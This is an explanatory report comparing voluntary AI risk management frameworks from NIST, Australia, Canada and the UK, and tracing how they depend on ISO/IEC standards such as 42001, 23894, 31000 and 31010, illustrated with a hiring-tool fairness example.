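# Voluntary AI risk management frameworks and their reliance on external standards

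## Frameworks, standards and risk assessment: the basic ideas

A voluntary AI risk management framework is a published scheme for managing the risks of artificial intelligence that no law requires organisations to follow. The best known is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released on 26 January 2023. Australia's government publishes another, the Guidance for AI Adoption. Organisations that follow such a scheme undertake to find out what their AI systems could do wrong, judge how serious it would be, and act on what they find. Frameworks mostly refer to standards for the details of how to do this. Standards are documents of requirements or guidance that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)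 agree through a formal process. How useful a framework is to an organisation therefore depends a good deal on what those standards contain.

### Risk and its assessment

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. People usually describe a risk by its source, the event that might happen, its consequences and its likelihood, which ISO allows them to express in words ("unlikely") or as a probability. The definition is not specific to AI, and *Risk*, an entry in the safety vocabulary of the EU's railway agency (ERA), repeats it word for word.

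A restaurant owner who serves chicken, for example, first sets risk criteria, the levels she will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Risk assessment then has three steps in ISO's scheme: she identifies the risks (undercooked meat can carry bacteria), analyses how likely an illness is and how bad it would be, and evaluates the result by comparing it with her criteria. The next stage is risk treatment. She can avoid the risk by taking chicken off the menu, reduce it by checking temperatures, share it by buying insurance, or accept it.

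Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. For example, the thermometer may be faulty, or a cook may forget to use it. ISO defines a control as a measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls do not always have the effect people assumed. Risk management is the wider term for all the coordinated activity by which an organisation directs and controls itself with regard to risk, including record-keeping, later reviews and deciding who is accountable for the result.

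How to combine likelihood and severity is less settled than it looks. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US framework, the risk of a harmful event is "a function of" the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. The simplest such function multiplies the two:

risk = probability × magnitude of harm

A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000. Many restaurant owners would still treat the first as worse, because losing $100,000 could close the business. NIST leaves open how to combine likelihood and severity, so an organisation that multiplies them and one that gives extra weight to disasters can both claim to use its definition of risk.

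NIST took much of this vocabulary from ISO and credits its sources. It quotes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000 and takes its definition of residual risk from ISO Guide 73, a risk vocabulary published in 2009. NIST says it adapted its passage on risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives) from the same guide. In its account of risk itself, the idea that impacts can be positive or negative comes from ISO 31000, while the pairing of magnitude and likelihood comes from a US government circular on managing information. NIST's dependence on outside standards therefore begins with its definitions, before it recommends any action.

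ISO expected others to borrow its terms. It intended its 2009 guide partly for developers of national and sector-specific standards, guides and codes of practice (ISO, 2009), and its newer vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022), numbered ISO 31073, is meant for the same users. The newer document appeared eleven months before NIST's framework, but NIST cites the older one. That probably did no harm, but it suggests that anyone who borrows from a standard also has to keep track of its editions.

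Although NIST borrowed from ISO 31000, the two differ on whose losses count. ISO 31000 covers risks that organisations face, measured against their objectives. NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. If an employer's screening software wrongly rejects good applicants, the applicants are harmed, but the employer may lose nothing by its own objectives. ISO does ask organisations to involve the people their decisions affect. Even so, an AI assessment that uses ISO's general method may overlook outsiders' interests unless its objectives explicitly include them.

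### Who writes frameworks, standards and regulations

In the NIST report *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) uses the ISO and IEC definition of a standard: a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Under World Trade Organization rules, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2022).

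By that test a framework and a standard are both voluntary, and they differ in who writes them. A single government agency, NIST, wrote the US framework. Congress directed the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the consultation that followed: a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST still controls the text, and the government of the day can direct NIST. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

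No single government can do that to an ISO standard. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Experts draft documents in technical committees, and the national bodies then vote on them. The first edition of ISO 31000, in 2009, needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted. A joint ISO and IEC committee, SC 42, drafts the AI standards. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), by September 2025 the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing national members, more than 800 experts, 40 publications and 61 active projects. ISO lists the OECD, the European Commission and Consumers International among the organisations that follow the work as liaisons.

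A regulation comes from a legislature, or from an authority acting under its laws, and binds everyone within its scope. The European Union's AI Act is the main example in this field. Standards and regulations can overlap, since a legislature can name a standard in a law and so attach legal consequences to a document intended to be voluntary.

### Kinds of standard

Published classifications of AI standards differ. *Standards at a glance*, from the British information service AI Standards Hub, separates standards for terminology, processes and management, testing and performance, measurement, and interfaces. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, groups them partly by whether they address an organisation, an individual system or an auditor. Someone about to assess a risk mostly wants to know what help a document will give, and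 four categories are enough for that.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its policies, roles and reviews. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the AI example, must establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of improvement. A process-guidance standard describes the steps of one task. ISO/IEC 42005 describes the steps of impact assessment, the study of what a system may do to people and society. ITU counts eight steps in its method.

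Test-method standards are narrower and fix how to measure something, so that two laboratories measuring the same system should get comparable results. One for AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), specifies ways to measure how well a machine-learning model sorts items into classes. Performance-threshold standards state what result is good enough. Medicine has long had these, for instance for the accuracy a device must reach before hospitals can treat it as safe, but they are hard to find in AI. The nearest case in ITU's survey is its own recommendation F.781.2 on medical software that uses AI, which ITU describes as specifying test protocols and "evidence thresholds". That wording suggests a minimum level of proof, which may not amount to a pass mark for accuracy.

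The supply of standards is uneven. According to a 2024 NIST plan quoted by Lane, relatively few of SC 42's projects had focused on measurement, and none dealt with monitoring how AI systems affect society once in use. The committee has since started a series of standards on testing AI, but its roadmap puts several parts about three years away and the part on systems that keep learning after release at least five years away.

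### Outcome, process and method

Any instruction about risk in a framework, standard or law can come at one of three levels: the outcome to reach, the process to follow or the method to use. The table compares the restaurant with an AI tool that shortlists job applicants.

| Level | Restaurant | Hiring tool | What the organisation still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Serve food that is safe to eat | Manage bias | How to look for the problem, how to measure it, what result is good enough |
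| Process | Work out where food could make someone ill, write down the precautions, review them yearly | Assess bias, document it, review it yearly | How to measure it, what result is good enough |
| Method | Probe the thickest part of each chicken portion and keep cooking anything below 75 °C | Compute this ratio on this sample and act below 0.8 | Very little, for this one hazard |

Suppose the ratio in the last row is the share of women the tool shortlists divided by the share of men. If it shortlists 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, and the employer has to act. Under the process instruction, a second employer with the same tool and applicants could choose another measure, such as whether the tool rejects well-qualified women more often than well-qualified men. If it found no difference, it could record that result and change nothing. Both employers would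 have assessed bias, documented it and scheduled a review, so both would satisfy the process instruction as written.

Rules at the method level make results comparable, but each rule covers only some cases. A cook who perfectly follows a rule about the temperature of chicken can still poison a customer with raw oysters. Somebody also has to choose the 75 °C or the 0.8 and defend the choice. Trade law has a related preference for flexibility. Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the WTO treaty on product rules, asks governments to specify technical regulations by performance rather than design wherever appropriate. This distinction matches the three levels only loosely, because a performance requirement can be an exact number.

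Management-system and process-guidance standards work mostly at the process level. Test methods and thresholds belong to the method level. Both are needed, because a threshold determines when someone must act on a test result, and an agreed test is the way to check whether the threshold has been met. A reference to a standard therefore does not always settle how to assess a risk. If a framework writer says "assess bias" and refers the reader to a management-system standard, the reader may find only a longer instruction to assess bias and still have to choose the ratio, sample and cut-off.

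### What counts as an AI assessment

Risk assessment is one of several things people call an assessment of AI. Others are audits, assurance, certification and conformity assessment, and people often don't distinguish between them. *AI assessments* (2025), a policy paper by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and the professional services firm EY, uses the term "AI assessment" for all of these, meaning a structured evaluation of a defined subject that ends in an outcome, judgement or conclusion. The paper distinguishes three types.

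Governance assessments determine whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and people in place to manage an AI system. Conformity assessments determine whether the system complies with relevant laws, standards or other requirements. Performance assessments measure, often in numbers, how well the system does its job, such as how accurate it is or whether it avoids discrimination. In a restaurant, a governance assessment would check who is responsible for food safety and what records they keep, a conformity assessment would compare the kitchen with the food code, and a performance assessment would measure the temperature of the cooked chicken.

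The types overlap, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. For example, an evaluation of a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 concerns both governance and conformity. Risk assessment draws on all three types rather than forming a separate one. Performance figures inform the analysis of a risk, a governance assessment can establish whether anyone carried out the analysis, and a conformity assessment can compare it with a written requirement. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable also requires risk criteria.

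ACCA and EY also compare what different policies have assessors examine, and the same three levels apply. They found no specified subject or detailed method for assessments under the G7's code of conduct on AI. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, gives instructions at the method level by requiring an independent party to calculate selection or scoring rates across demographic categories. ACCA and EY say a policy can define assessment criteria directly or refer to technical standards, but either way the criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. EY and many of ACCA's members earn fees from such work, so their advice that companies consider voluntary assessments deserves some caution, though their classification is still useful.

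### The main documents, 2018 to 2026

The order of publication explains some of the gaps between frameworks and standards. NIST released its framework eleven months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, so organisations that use the two together are combining documents that were finished separately. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of its framework, and ISO has marked the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 for revision.

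| Date | Document | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | ISO 31000, second edition: general risk management guidelines | ISO |
| February 2022 | ISO 31073: risk vocabulary | ISO |
| October 2022 | ISO/IEC TS 4213: measuring classification performance | ISO/IEC |
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST |
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001: AI management systems | ISO and IEC |
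| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union |
| July 2024 | Generative AI Profile, a version of the US framework for systems that produce text, images and the like | NIST |
| 2025 | ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42006 on bodies that audit AI management systems | ISO and IEC |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, with instructions to revise the US framework | White House |
| October 2025 | Guidance for AI Adoption | Australian government |
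| April 2026 | Concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure | NIST |

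## What the frameworks ask for and what they leave open

The US framework and Australia's guidance both list many things an organisation should have in place before and after it starts using an AI system. Nearly all the items are outcomes or processes. Few are methods, and none of those covers how to decide whether a test result is acceptable.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST divides its framework into two parts. The first discusses risk and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and fairness. The second, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out what organisations should achieve. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories.

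| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up policies, roles and a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Map | Describe the system, its setting and the people it could affect | 5 | 18 | The organisation records how likely and how large each impact is (5.1) |
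| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 | The organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (2.11) |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, and do it | 4 | 13 | Someone has the means and the duty to switch off a system that misbehaves (2.4) |

Suppose an employer wants to use the framework for a tool that shortlists job applicants. Under Govern, it decides who answers for the tool and how often to review it. Under Map, it writes down what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. Under Measure, it picks metrics for the risks it found, starting with the most significant, and records any risks it will not or cannot measure. The employer also involves people who did not build the tool. Under Manage, it decides again whether to proceed, ranks the risks, treats them and documents those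 that remain.

NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern, move to Map and then to Measure or Manage, repeating the work as the system and its setting change. Govern applies throughout the other three. Working through the framework's thorough list would catch things that a hurried employer might miss. For example, Manage 2.1 includes considering alternatives that do not use AI, which is easy to forget once someone has bought the software.

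Organisations have a lot of freedom in how they use the list. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets organisations apply all the subcategories or only some.

The subcategories are also undemanding, in that about half of the 72 call for the organisation to document something and none contains a numerical limit. Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark. It calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, under Map 1.5, so an employer that tolerates a lot of risk can meet Measure 2.6 quite easily. Manage 1.4 defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", but the Core gives no unit for adding, say, a privacy breach to an unfair rejection.

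Only one of the framework's 72 subcategories, Map 3.4, mentions technical standards. It concerns the proficiency of the people who operate the system, and it names no specific standard. NIST puts most of its references to standards in definitions, reading lists and crosswalks, which are tables that match the items in one document to those in another.

### Following one subcategory into the Playbook

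The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, offers more detail. For each subcategory, it gives background, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list. The Playbook is also voluntary, and organisations can take as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

Measure 2.11 is a good test of how detailed the guidance gets, because fairness is well studied and has many established metrics. The Core's entire instruction is that fairness and bias, as identified under Map, "are evaluated and results are documented". NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, lists two dozen suggested actions for the same subcategory. The first is a fairness assessment in several steps. The employer identifies the types of harm (such as denying people an opportunity, or stereotyping them) and the groups that might be harmed, including overlapping groups such as older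 women. It then quantifies the harms and looks for differences that matter in context, both between and within groups.

For the quantifying step, NIST's examples of general metrics include demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. NIST also recommends adding custom metrics developed with the affected communities. The hiring tool in the earlier example shortlists 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Suppose that 36 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified, and that the tool shortlists 27 of the qualified women and 45 of the qualified men. The other 3 women and 5 men on the shortlist are unqualified.

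| Metric | What it compares | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants shortlisted | 30/100 = 30% | 50/100 = 50% | 20 points |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 27/36 = 75% | 45/60 = 75% | 0 points |
| Equalized odds | The share above, and also the share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 75% and 3/64 = 4.7% | 75% and 5/40 = 12.5% | 0 and 7.8 points |

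The right metric depends partly on why fewer of the women count as qualified, and on who decided what "qualified" means. If the employer's definition of a qualified applicant is biased, the equal opportunity metric will hide the bias.

The employer's next decision is how large a gap to accept. The Playbook suggests that organisations "define acceptable levels of difference in performance" in accordance with their policies, business requirements, regulation, law and ethical standards. It also suggests defining what to do if the gap exceeds those levels. NIST does not provide a limit, a formula for finding one or a way to settle conflicts between, for example, business requirements and ethical standards.

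The reading list does not fill the gap either. Most of its approximately thirty entries are academic papers, and only one is an ISO/IEC document, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias in AI systems. NIST does not say which part of the report to use, or for what purpose.

NIST has a reason for not setting a numerical limit. It points out that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application, and a single limit for hiring tools, medical scanners and chatbots would make little sense. This is a good argument against putting a number in a framework that covers every use of AI, but a weaker one against a number for hiring tools alone, where the decision, the people affected and the relevant law are much the same from one employer to the next.

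### Profiles

NIST addresses particular uses through use-case profiles, which it defines as implementations of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting or application, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A profile could in principle supply the missing numbers, but the definition suggests that it often won't, because the profile again depends on the user's own risk tolerance.

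The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the main profile so far. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and attaches suggested actions to the subcategories of the Core. This helps a good deal with identifying risks, because an organisation no longer has to compile its own list from nothing. NIST describes the actions as a way to manage risk in line with an organisation's own goals and priorities, which leaves the organisation to choose among them.

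The next profile may be stricter. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines NIST's plans for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. Operators of these systems often need deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and equipment that fails safely. The note's examples include monitoring systems hardened against hostile inputs, robots with fail-safe controllers, and stability-control software with verifiable performance guarantees. The profile should also help operators tell suppliers what they require, which would give it some force in contracts even though it is voluntary.

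Sheh and Stanley do not name the standards the profile will use. They write that it aims to "align with, contextualize, reference, interpret, adapt" and help put into practice existing and upcoming guidance. They ask readers which standards, policies and industry conventions it should align with, and where current guidance is confusing, contradictory or incomplete. These questions show that the work is at an early stage. As of April 2026, an operator could learn from the note what kind of evidence NIST had in mind, but not how much would be enough.

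NIST gives more detail on method in a separate draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which it released for comment in August 2026. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. An organisation that follows it should end up with a better-designed test than one that starts from Measure 2.11 alone. Two organisations could still build different tests for the same system, so their results might not be comparable.

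### Australia: from ten guardrails to six practices

Australia's government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024. Despite its name, it was a voluntary framework written by government and not the product of a standards body. It consisted of ten guardrails, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out in this order:

1. accountability
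2. risk management
3. data governance and security
4. testing and monitoring
5. human control
6. telling users about AI
7. letting people challenge outcomes
8. sharing information along the supply chain
9. keeping records
10. engaging stakeholders

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources used firmer language than NIST. It wrote that organisations "must" complete risk assessments on an ongoing basis, and that fully adopting the standard meant adopting all ten guardrails. It also expected that the resulting documents might be used in conformity assessments that a future law could require in high-risk settings. But like NIST, it left the central question to organisations, which set their own risk tolerance and then their own criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks, taking into account the likely harm to users.

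In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI, replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) reports that technical experts and companies already advanced in AI told the consultation they valued being able to compare their own procedures with the 2024 standard. Most of industry wanted shorter guidance that was easier to act on and suited to non-technical readers, particularly those in small and medium-sized businesses. Respondents also asked for more help with buying AI systems and with marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.

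The Centre responded mainly by publishing two versions of the guidance. Foundations is for smaller organisations and beginners, while the longer Implementation practices are for governance professionals and technical experts. Alongside these, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) offers a screening tool and templates for an AI policy and a register of AI systems. It also covers developers, whereas the 2024 standard focused on deployers, the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service.

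Much of the reduction from ten guardrails to six practices came from regrouping. Accountability, risk management and human control each kept their own practice (1, 3 and 6). Stakeholder engagement and the right to challenge outcomes moved into practice 2, on understanding impacts. Practice 4, on sharing information, absorbed the guardrails on supply chains, records and informing users, and practice 5 combined testing with data governance and security. The practices contain scattered items on buying AI, such as asking a supplier for its test methods and checking that they fit the buyer's own acceptance criteria. Only one item covers marking AI-generated content, and it refers to a separate guide.

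The National Artificial Intelligence Centre says it carried over every practice from the 2024 standard, and it provides a crosswalk to help users of that standard find them. The crosswalk is unreliable. It cites items under headings 2.4, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.6, which do not exist in the guidance. Item 1.2.1, which should introduce a list of responsibilities shared with suppliers, instead repeats the text of item 1.1.2 on staff competencies. Someone probably renumbered a draft without updating everything. These errors are small, but an organisation that followed the 2024 standard cannot use the crosswalk alone to show that it also follows the new guidance.

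### The seven assessment steps

The 2025 guidance is more specific than the 2024 version about how to assess a risk. The 2024 version called for a documented risk assessment for each AI system, with an impact assessment where people might be harmed. Practice 3.2.3 of the 2025 guidance breaks the risk assessment into seven steps, (a) to (g).

Before starting, the organisation sorts its systems to find those that may pose an enhanced or unacceptable risk. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre supplies questions for this, such as whether the system makes decisions with a legal or significant effect on an individual and whether it will operate in a public space. Each "yes" indicates a higher level of risk, but the guidance does not specify how many make a system high-risk. For a simple process, it refers readers to separate screening questions.

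Steps (a) to (c) mostly identify risks. In (a), the organisation uses what it learned from consulting stakeholders to assess how severe and how likely the harms to them are. For the hiring tool, the stakeholders include the applicants it rejects. In (b), the organisation adds legal, commercial and reputational risks to itself, including the risk of breaking its own commitments, such as those on accessibility. Step (c) covers risks in how the organisation handles data, before and after training the model. The employer might find that it had no right to reuse old applications as training data.

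In step (d), the analysis, the organisation uses "risk models" to trace the sources and pathways through which the system could produce the risks it has identified. For example, a hiring tool might favour applicants without career breaks because it learned from the records of mostly male staff. The Centre does not name a risk model or explain how to build one. It takes its definition of risk analysis from the EU's code of practice under the AI Act, which was written for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. That may be why this step is rather demanding for an ordinary employer. The order is also slightly awkward, because the organisation has to estimate likelihood in (a), before it has traced the causes in (d), and will probably need to revise its first estimates.

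In step (e), the organisation compares the level of each risk with criteria it has set in advance, or with criteria from regulators or stakeholders. NIST's instructions on fairness stop at the same point. The Centre leaves the levels to the organisation, but says the organisation's criteria should include the significance and likelihood of harm to affected stakeholders. An employer that looked only at its own legal costs would not meet this requirement.

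In steps (f) and (g), the organisation documents any uses or qualities of the system that carry an unacceptable risk and communicates the assessment to relevant stakeholders in a clear format.

Overall, the sequence follows ISO's division of risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, with reporting added at the end. Besides the missing criteria, it has two weak points. First, the sentence introducing the steps includes an instruction to evaluate the consequence of *not* deploying the system, but none of the seven steps covers this. Human recruiters can be biased too, and an employer that has never examined its existing process cannot tell whether the tool would make things better or worse. Second, step (a) puts harm to other people first, whereas a note in the Centre's glossary describes risk assessment as emphasising financial, reputational and legal consequences for the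 organisation. An assessor should follow step (a), since the glossary's description would leave out most of what can go wrong for applicants.

### Two shorter schemes

Unlike the US and Australian documents, Canada's September 2023 voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI is signed by companies. Signatories commit to six outcomes, such as safety and transparency, and to measures under each. They agree to assess the reasonably foreseeable adverse impacts of their systems and to benchmark their models against "recognized standards". The code does not name these standards, and few were available in 2023.

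In November 2024, the UK government opened a consultation on AI Management Essentials, a draft self-assessment questionnaire mainly for small and medium-sized companies. The government based it on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act, so a small company can learn the main points of all three without reading them. The questionnaire covers how companies manage AI but doesn't evaluate their products, so a company could answer well and still have a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly.

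### What each framework fixes and what it leaves open

| Framework | What it fixes | What it leaves to the organisation | Standards it names | Words it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) and Playbook | Four functions, 72 subcategories, suggested actions | Which subcategories to apply, metrics, acceptable levels, risk tolerance | None in the Core's subcategories; some in definitions and reading lists | NIST will "continue to align" it with "applicable international standards" |
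| Critical infrastructure profile, concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026) | Only the aims so far | Still open | None yet | "align with, contextualize, reference, interpret, adapt" |
| Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) | Ten guardrails, all needed for complete adoption | Risk tolerance, risk criteria, assessment method | ISO/IEC 42001:2023; also the NIST framework | "align with" |
| Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Six practices, seven assessment steps | Risk tolerance, most risk criteria, risk models, test methods | ISO/IEC 42001:2023; also the NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile | "draw on and are aligned with"; "consistent with" |
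| Canada's voluntary code (2023) | Six outcomes, with measures for each | Test methods, benchmarks, acceptable results | None | "recognized standards" |
| UK AI Management Essentials, draft (2024) | Questions about how a company manages AI | Tests of the AI system itself, acceptable results | ISO/IEC 42001; also the NIST framework and the EU AI Act | Presents them as its sources |

All of these frameworks specify which subjects an organisation should address, and most specify which records it should keep. They let the organisation choose how to measure a risk and, with few exceptions, what level of risk is acceptable. Australia's seven steps are the most specific assessment instructions in the table, but they still depend on criteria set elsewhere.

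The frameworks use "align with", "draw on" and "consistent with" to describe a resemblance between two documents. These phrases do not require an organisation to apply the standard, or mean that following the framework will also meet the standard. In the Australian case, even the resemblance is hard to check, because the crosswalk in the guidance's appendix covers only the 2024 document and does not show which clause of ISO/IEC 42001 corresponds to which practice.

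The Australian guidance shows that a framework can refer to outside documents more firmly. For cybersecurity, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to apply the Essential Eight Maturity Model, an Australian government scheme that grades how fully an organisation has put eight security measures in place. An auditor could check whether an organisation had followed this instruction. The Centre could be this specific because the scheme already existed. For most other AI risks, the Centre had no equally specific document to name.

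The references also tend to lead to ISO/IEC 42001. Both Australian documents and the British draft name it and the NIST framework, and NIST undertakes to align its framework with international standards. An employer who follows these references will still not know whether a 20-point gap between men and women is too large. To answer that, the employer has to look for a more specific standard, find a legal rule or decide for itself.

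## Choosing the standards to work from

The references in these frameworks repeatedly lead to the same five standards. Australia's guidance refers to ISO/IEC 42001, which refers in its notes to ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO 31000, and IEC 31010 describes techniques for carrying out the ISO 31000 process. ISO/IEC 42001 also leads to ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment.

| Standard | Current edition | Subject | Where it leads next |
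|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | First, December 2023 | Management system for AI | ISO/IEC 23894, in notes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | First, February 2023 | Risk management for AI | ISO 31000, 2018 edition |
| ISO 31000 | Second, February 2018; revision under way | Risk management in general | No binding references |
| IEC 31010 | Second, June 2019 | Risk assessment techniques | Other documents that describe each technique fully |
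| ISO/IEC 42005 | First, 2025 | Impact assessment for AI | Annexes on use with ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 |

### From the framework to the management system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, which standards writers mark with the word "shall". The other four give guidance and mostly use "should", so ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the five that an organisation can be certified against.

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC (2023) contains most of what an assessor needs. It requires the organisation to set risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and to define an assessment process that follows ISO's general sequence and ranks the risks for treatment. It usefully adds that repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". An employer that measured demographic parity one year and found a 20-point gap could not easily switch to equal opportunity the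 next year, report a gap of zero and call the problem solved. However, the clause does not stop another employer from choosing equal opportunity from the start.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also broader than ISO 31000, because its risk analysis must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. But as in ISO 31000, the organisation identifies risks in relation to its own objectives, so it could still miss harm to applicants. The main safeguard is clause 6.1.4, which requires a process for assessing impacts on people. The organisation can use the findings when it analyses consequences.

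Under Clause 6.1.3, which covers risk treatment, the organisation chooses its controls and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls in the annex under nine objectives. The organisation does not have to adopt them all. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An employer that buys its hiring tool might include the control on suppliers and exclude the one on objectives for responsible development, because it does not develop AI. An outsider who obtains the statement can dispute those reasons, so the statement is probably the most useful document for anyone checking the organisation's work. Designated managers must also approve the treatment plan and the acceptance of any residual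 risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains little on how to do any of this. In the introduction, ISO/IEC writes that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and suggests that organisations combine generally accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience. A note cites the NIST framework on the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle. An employer that follows a framework's reference to the standard can therefore be referred back to a framework.

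Notes under clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 refer to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on carrying out risk management, but these notes are not requirements. The only outside document that ISO/IEC 42001 lists as binding is a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, so an organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without using ISO/IEC 23894.

### From the management system to the risk process

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, and an assessor needs both documents open at once. ISO 31000 is 16 pages long. After the definitions, it sets out eight principles (for example, that risk management should involve stakeholders and use the best available information), then a clause on how leaders build risk management into an organisation, and then the risk management process. The process includes consulting people, defining the scope and criteria before assessing and treating risks, and monitoring, recording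 and reporting.

ISO/IEC 23894 adds to ISO 31000 in some clauses but not others. The European edition, which reproduces the 2023 text unchanged, gives AI-specific advice on five of the eight principles (ISO/IEC, 2024). The entry for each of the other three is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The clauses on implementation, evaluation and improvement only refer back to ISO 31000.

ISO/IEC's other additions are practical. It advises organisations to keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI, and to consider whether staff will lose expertise as they come to rely on a system. It notes that stakeholders can help define fairness criteria and identify what counts as bias. It also suggests that organisations can compare the risks of an AI system with those of any existing system it replaces, a comparison missing from Australia's seven steps.

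The standard also covers risk identification in detail. NIST's crosswalk for it lists separate sub-clauses on assets and their value, risk sources, potential events and outcomes, existing controls, and consequences. Two annexes list common AI-related objectives and risk sources. Someone who has never assessed an AI system would get more from these lists than from ISO 31000 alone.

ISO/IEC 23894 refers specifically to the 2018 edition of ISO 31000. The catalogue page for that edition, ISO (2018), shows that ISO reviewed it in 2023 and confirmed it as current. By 1 March 2026, ISO had taken a committee draft of a new edition to stage 30.60, the close of the comment period. Because ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition by date, it will still refer to that edition after the new one appears, until ISO and IEC update it. An assessor should keep the 2018 text and record which edition the assessment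 used.

### The catalogue of techniques

ISO 31000 describes what to find out but leaves the choice of technique to the assessor. IEC 31010, which ISO sells in a bundle with ISO 31000, describes techniques the assessor can use. It sorts its 42 entries into ten groups by purpose and includes a table showing which steps of the ISO 31000 process each entry suits (IEC, 2019).

The restaurant owner would find a standard food safety method there, called hazard analysis and critical control points. Candidates for a hiring tool include the structured what-if technique, in which a group works through prompts about what could go wrong; fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes; and bow tie analysis, which diagrams an event's causes and consequences, with the controls between them.

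None of the 42 entries is specific to AI, and they do not include fairness metrics such as equal opportunity. IEC describes the entries as summaries, with references to other documents for more detail. It places the risk matrix, a coloured grid of likelihood against consequence, among the techniques for recording and reporting. Someone who fills in the grid can present judgements about likelihood, but usually needs another technique to arrive at them.

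A clause on selecting techniques helps the assessor, who still has to choose which ones to use. The assessor also has to decide on the risk criteria, even with guidance, as the hiring tool's 20-point gap shows.

| Document | What it contributes to deciding whether a 20-point gap is acceptable |
|---|---|
| NIST Playbook | The suggestion to define acceptable differences |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A duty to have criteria, and to assess in a way that allows comparison over time |
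| ISO/IEC 23894 | The advice that stakeholders can help define fairness criteria |
| ISO 31000 | A place for the criteria in the process, before the assessment starts |
| IEC 31010 | Techniques for weighing the gap, such as cost/benefit analysis |

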